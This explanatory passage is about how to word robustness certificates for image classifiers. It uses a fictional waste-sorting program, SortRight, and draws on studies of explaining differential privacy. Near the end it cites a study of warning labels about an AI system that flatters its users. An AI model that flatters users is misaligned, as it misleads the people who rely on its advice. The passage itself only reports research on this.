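They also go too far when they argue that developers can currently learn something reliable only from a certificate's absence. A certificate may be absent just because the bound was too loose or the sample too small. Certified accuracy on a labelled test set is also useful when it is high enough, because it gives a lower limit on accuracy, for inputs like those in the test set, against any attacker who stays within the radius.

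### How to word a certificate

Suppose a company sells SortRight, a fictional program that sorts photographs of waste into 20 materials. Its product note reads:

> SortRight is certified robust against adversarial attacks.

A buyer can't tell from this which attacks the certificate covers, how many photographs have one, or whether the certified answers are right. A better note would be longer:

> On 10,000 labelled test photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, SortRight gave the right answer for 80%. For 62%, the answer was both right and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of this size could move one colour value by half its range, or every value by about a third of a level out of 255. The certificates do not cover larger changes, which include most stickers, rotations and changes in lighting. A certificate means that an answer is stable within the radius,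 but the answer can still be wrong, as it was for another 6% of the test photographs. The 62% figure assumes that the original label stays right after any change within the radius. SortRight cannot tell whether someone altered a photograph before sending it. Each certificate uses 10,000 random samples, and the chance of a false certificate was at most 1 in 1,000 for each photograph tested. These results apply to version 4.1, using 32-bit arithmetic on the processor and software listed in the manual, with noisy pixels rounded to whole levels. They do not apply to fast mode, which classifies each photograph only once, or to the 8-bit version for phones.

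The longer note lets a buyer work out how often certified answers are right. SortRight certified 68% of the test photographs at this radius, and about 91% of those certified answers (62 of every 68) were right. This figure applies only to unaltered photographs like those in the test set.

The note gives examples of what a change could do because a radius means little by itself. Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 might contain every image in one dataset and only one image in another. The note also lists what the certificates leave out, because participants in Xiong and colleagues' experiments did best on the consequences that a description spelled out.

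The chance of a false certificate appears as "1 in 1,000" for a similar reason. In a test on 963 people, *What Are the Chances?* (2023) compared three ways of explaining the probabilities behind differential privacy. The two that used odds worked better than the one that used examples of the system's output.

Not every reader needs all of these details. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), researchers asked privacy experts what a label for differential privacy should contain. Of the ten who gave a view on ε, seven considered it very important for technical readers, but only four did for the public. The experts agreed most about stating the unit of privacy, which is exactly what the guarantee protects. The equivalent for a robustness certificate is the perturbation set. A short version of the SortRight note could therefore leave out the number of samples but should still state which changes the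 certificates cover.

Even a clear note may not change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a warning that an AI system tended to flatter its users. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the system but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The makers of SortRight should therefore test their note on buyers before publishing it. They could ask the buyers whether the certificates cover a sticker and which other safeguards they would still use.
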